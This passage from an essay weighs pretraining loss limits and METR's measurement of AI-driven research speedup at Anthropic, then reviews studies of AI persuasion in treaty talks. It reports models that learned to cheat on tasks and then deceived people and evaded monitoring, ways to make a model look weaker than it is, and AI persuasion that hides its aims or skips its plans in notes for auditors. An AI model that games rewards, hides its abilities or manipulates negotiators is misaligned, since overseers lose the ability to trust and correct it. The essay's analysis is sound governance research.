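A loss limit has an important advantage over the treaty's cap on arithmetic operations, which gets weaker as methods improve. Better pretraining methods lower the loss, so a loss limit accounts for them, whether people or AI systems found them. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, makes a similar point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

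Companies would first need to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another splits it into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70. The second model's total loss is slightly higher, at 910 against 900, even though its average is much lower. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would make the results comparable, provided every company used the same test documents.

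### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan, writing for Anthropic on 4 December, published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw drawbacks in using it as a limit because it misses later gains, companies can manipulate it, and limiting it may encourage riskier training.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Pretraining loss cannot register any of the resulting improvement. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

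| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

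These models are all from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining at OpenAI was improving slowly. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Pretraining has improved rapidly since then, so a loss limit might restrain companies more now than Kaplan's examples suggest.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

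capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

The last term is the rate at which models improve when their loss stays the same. That rate was 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. Ivanov concluded that a loss limit could at most reduce progress to about half its current speed, with a range from about a third to three quarters. He doesn't know whether the same would hold for the leading companies' private models. If those companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, but its gains might run out without better pretrained models.

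Kaplan's most direct safety concern is that shift of effort. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting a high score, and a model can sometimes get one by cheating. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, though nobody had trained them to. A limit that pushed companies towards more of this training could slow AI progress while making each new model more dangerous.

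### Cheating and stockpiling

To get around a loss limit, a company would have to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a crude way to do this, which is to train the model never to output the letter Z. The model would then give probability zero to any token containing a Z, and since −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test documents would make its loss infinite. But it could still write excellent programs by avoiding the letter.

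An auditor would notice this trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at a time. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it had hidden abilities. Pachocki didn't name anyone to do this.

The limit also wouldn't stop researchers from finding better methods. Suppose a company obeys it for a year while its researchers make training six times as efficient. If the limit is then relaxed, or the company breaks it, the next training run can use the full improvement. Thieves or former employees could also take the methods to a company that never accepted the limit.

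Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay is useful even if some catching up follows, and companies could improve a weak standard once they had one. They would also prefer to limit the search for better pretraining methods, but this would raise the same problem as the treaty, which is deciding which research to forbid.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, which would be easy to apply but would make companies cut safety research too. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some safety and product work, accepting that this makes the limit harder to judge. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

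### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Amodei is more worried about AI speeding up AI research than about prediction errors, so a speed limit could apply to that speedup instead. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

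They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. Their main calculation, which used AECI scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

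METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration but was very unsure of that figure. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it would arise under any speed limit, because the best evidence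 of how fast a company is moving often reveals its methods.

Even with full access, METR's researchers remained uncertain, as did Anthropic's. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report this division to the public, along with how much research AI does and how well people oversee it.

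Small differences in measurement can matter a lot when a rule depends on a threshold. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

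If a law had forbidden companies to go more than 1.5 times as fast as before, METR's main estimate suggests that Anthropic would have broken it. Some of the alternative analyses suggest that Anthropic would have complied, and its lawyers would surely have used one of those to defend it.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that models now get nearly full marks on many tests, and such tests cannot show how much better one model is than another.

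### A simple rule and an uncertain measurement

Anyone can understand "do not train a model with a loss below 0.70", and a programmer can calculate the loss from the formula. The calculation is about as simple as the Montreal Protocol's for a country's use of CFCs. But nobody can explain what an AI with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do, whereas chemists could explain what a tonne of CFCs would do to the ozone layer. Pachocki wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be" about the range he expects models to enter next. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

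People can use a measurement without understanding why it works. Doctors could do this with doses of aspirin because the same dose had much the same effect each time. Loss seems less dependable, since models with almost the same loss differed by 22 points in Kaplan's figures.

The proposal therefore meets the criterion about steps but not the one about main effects. Researchers only partly understand the principle behind it. A lower loss generally goes with greater ability, but they have no theory that connects particular losses to particular abilities. Unless auditors had very good access, a company could use a poor loss figure to hide a stronger model. Because the rule relies on this measurement, the plan is opaque by the strict definition, even though the rule itself is legible.

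Regulators could still make the plan safer without superhuman intelligence by setting the limit well below the level they fear, just as engineers put less load on a cable when they are unsure of its strength. This would allow less AI development, and the less reliable the measurement, the closer a cautious limit would come to a halt. If METR's figure of 1.9 could really be 2.9, then a regulator who wanted to keep the true acceleration below 2 would have to step in when the measured figure reached about 1.3.

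### Would going slower end the danger?

A slowdown helps if safety research can catch up in the meantime. Suppose, as in Dewey's argument, that every new generation of AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that researchers need five years to learn how to make AI safe. If companies release two generations a year, humanity has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of surviving all ten. At one generation a year, it has to survive only five, and the chance rises to about 90%.

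The benefit of slowing down disappears if researchers need to study ten generations of AI before they learn how to make it safe. That will take ten years at the slower speed, and the chance of survival will still be 82%. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on today's models being good enough to learn from, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If AI systems do more of the safety research themselves, slowing their improvement will also slow some of that research.

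A longer wait also gives developers that never agreed to the limit time to catch up, and some of them might take fewer precautions than the companies that slowed down. This is why Amodei wants to combine pacing with export controls, which would delay Chinese developers temporarily.

A speed limit alone would not end the acute risk period, because companies that obeyed it would still eventually build a dangerous AI. Pachocki's version could do more, since developers would have to stop at each limit until they met the agreed milestone. But if they failed to meet it for many years, the speed limit would become a ban on further progress. The companies would then have to keep a promise that cost them more each year, and governments would need most of the inspections in MIRI's treaty to keep other developers from overtaking them.

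## Using AI to win agreement to a simple plan

Governments could sign MIRI's draft treaty now, but they don't want to. If a plan would work and everyone can understand it, only agreement is missing, and someone might ask a powerful AI to secure it. A lawyer could still explain every article of the treaty, but people might not understand how the AI got two rival governments to sign it.

Yudkowsky made a version of this objection when he told Ngo that arguments compelling enough to persuade world leaders would amount to superhuman manipulation. He doesn't expect much from milder help either. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes a passage from *AGI Ruin* in which he says that releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to give everyone scientifically literate arguments would be "cool" but would not stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. If he is right on both counts, honest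 help is too weak, and people cannot check any help that would be strong enough.

An AI could also try to persuade the inspectors who check a machine for flaws. If it won them over, it would no longer have to hide a flaw from them.

### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

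The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
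| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any stage of their earlier conversations. This helped them by about a point, which could have been chance.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they brought in about 7 pence more per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 brought in 21 pence more.

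Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. People who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more to the charity. This matters because a treaty has to last for decades. MIRI's draft lets a country leave with a year's notice, so a president who signed after one persuasive conversation could later change their mind and withdraw. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research.

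### Why it works

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

They think the extra words mattered because they contained more claims that someone could check. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed-down one about 12. Across the different groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false ones helped too. People could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

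*Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of a conversation matter when an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments weakened its effect. Telling it to give relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade anyone did not detectably weaken the effect, and belief in the theories still fell by about 12 points. Halving the length of the conversation also made no detectable difference, though it cut the number of claims by a third, which suggests that more claims may add little beyond some point.

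Facts worked well there partly because they supported the AI's position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told AIs to argue for or against a conspiracy theory and let them lie. Among 3,996 Americans, the AIs could substantially raise or lower belief in the conspiracy. People who heard the case for it rated the AI as more informative. But instructing the AI to say only accurate things made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections undid the increase in belief.

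The AI persuades by making many relevant points quickly, as a barrister might, and not by anything like hypnosis. Anyone can look up the claims in the transcript afterwards, but nobody can keep up during the conversation, because 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. Like the drawings for an office tower, today's persuasive AI is hard to check largely because there is so much to check, so more time and more checkers would help.

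A superintelligence might still find methods nobody would recognise, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, and experiments on today's AIs can't rule this out.

### Hidden persuasion and the world outside

So far, hidden persuasion by AI has worked much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

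The secret chatbot could only try to persuade people when its subject came up, and most people don't often ask for help with economic policy. The result may therefore reflect how rarely hidden persuasion had an opportunity to work, rather than how well it works when it has one. A minister who uses an AI every day to prepare for treaty talks would give it many more opportunities.

Even open persuasion has had little visible effect outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli describes a campaign in the November 2026 American elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those, or two or three of every thousand voters texted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks the hard part is getting people's attention.

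This is less reassuring for treaties than for elections, because a treaty between the United States and China needs the attention of perhaps a few hundred officials, who are paid to give it. But these officials also face opposing pressure from advisers, rivals and national interests, which Hackenburg's volunteers mostly did not.

### Help that people can check

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Much of what an AI could do to win support for a treaty is persuasion. It could write out the case for signing, with sources, and draft terms for lawyers to scrutinise. It could also help design a demonstration of some dangerous ability that laboratories in both countries could repeat.

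Mediation is harder to classify. Suppose the United States will not sign unless inspectors make at least 20 visits a year, and China will accept no more than 30. Neither wants to reveal its limit to the other, so each tells it to an AI, which proposes 25. Both governments can see that 25 is acceptable, but so are 21 and 29, and neither could tell if the AI had favoured its rival. They could instead use a ten-line program that both could read and that splits the difference. But each would then have a reason to exaggerate its limit, and the talks might fail even though a deal was possible.

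An AI may also have an advantage as a mediator because it isn't a person. Researchers quoted in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* found that people are more open to an opposing view, and less hostile to the other side, when they think the message comes from an AI. In Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), all the participants talked to an AI, but some thought it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were easier to persuade, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. Negotiators who stop arguing may reach a deal sooner, but they may also miss its flaws.

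An AI that wants a signature could also mislead people with true statements, by mentioning only the facts in favour. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) shows how hard it is to write a rule against this. Its AI agents discussed AI policy with members of the public under instructions not to manipulate, deceive or threaten anyone. The examples given were aggressive emotional appeals and false claims about what a celebrity believes, which don't cover a one-sided selection of facts. Auditors could read the private notes in which the agents could make plans, but an agent need not write down everything it is doing.

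One rough test is whether the persuasion would still work if its target knew about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot is meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. Some of its persuasiveness therefore depends on people not knowing its purpose. The test is imperfect because a warning can also make people dismiss good arguments.

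Governments could take simple precautions, such as publishing every conversation between an AI and a negotiator, letting opponents of the treaty use an equally capable AI, and having people who have never discussed the treaty with an AI review the final text. These would work well against an AI that wins agreement by piling up claims, but publishing the transcripts would make things worse if the AI could mislead anyone who read them.

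### Many acts by many institutions

Andrew Critch would object to some AI-made campaigns for a ban even if every word were true. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he lists ways an AI company might forcibly shut down its competitors. These include hacking, tiny robots, and "social sabotage", in which an AI produces mass media campaigns to get the competitors closed by legal means. The resulting law might be easy to understand, but Critch worries that a company planning any of this frightens its rivals, who then hurry to build their own AI first and take more risks.

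He would have companies show surprising new abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted such abilities were possible, and let those outsiders help regulate AI. The company leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026 have done something like this, though they are not neutral about the rules.

In a later post, Critch calls the broader idea a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He thinks a process is safer because it changes the world a piece at a time and doesn't require hiring people willing to attack their neighbours.

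Spreading the decision across several institutions also makes secret manipulation harder. If an AI had an even chance of deceiving each of ten institutions, and they judged independently, its chance of deceiving all ten would be 1 in 1,024. But their judgments might not be independent if they all took advice from the same AI. Honest advocates would also find it harder to succeed, because they too would have to convince all ten.

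Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, replied to Critch that a process with more steps and participants invites design by committee, and that the delay could doom a good plan. He expected that something "local, discrete, and act-like" would eventually be necessary. He also worried that a process could be harder to understand than a single act, because flaws are harder to spot in a plan with many layers. Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run the pulse devices and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He thought Critch's plan sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. A commenter on the earlier post had similarly complained that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

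Yudkowsky is right about the example, which Critch said needed many more details. The Montreal Protocol is a better one, since many institutions carried it out and it still had decisive steps, such as the ban on trade with non-members. But countries didn't sign it until 13 years after Molina and Rowland published the chemistry behind it. If rivals would follow the first dangerous AI within a year or two, a process that slow would have to be nearly finished before the danger was obvious to everyone.

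### A moratorium as a pivotal act

Some people think there is no need to choose between a pivotal act and a process. They argue that a pivotal act need not be carried out by one company alone, so an ordinary international moratorium would count as one if it held for long enough. They doubt that a moratorium would hold with today's tools, and would use limited AIs to improve computer security and the monitoring of chips. The AIs would then strengthen a plan that people had already agreed to.

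Others reply that a pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky described needs enforcement tools so powerful that no government would agree to use them. Using them anyway would surprise most of the world's leaders, and the loss of trust could lead to war. This is a serious problem for nanomachines but much less of one for inspectors, because governments can read what powers the inspectors would have before signing an agreement.

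If it worked, MIRI's treaty would count as a pivotal act under the definition used here, and carrying it out would be the kind of process Critch wants. He objects to pivotal acts mainly because somebody forces them on everyone else. A treaty avoids this only if the governments that sign it really consent, and they would not be consenting if an AI had tricked them into signing.
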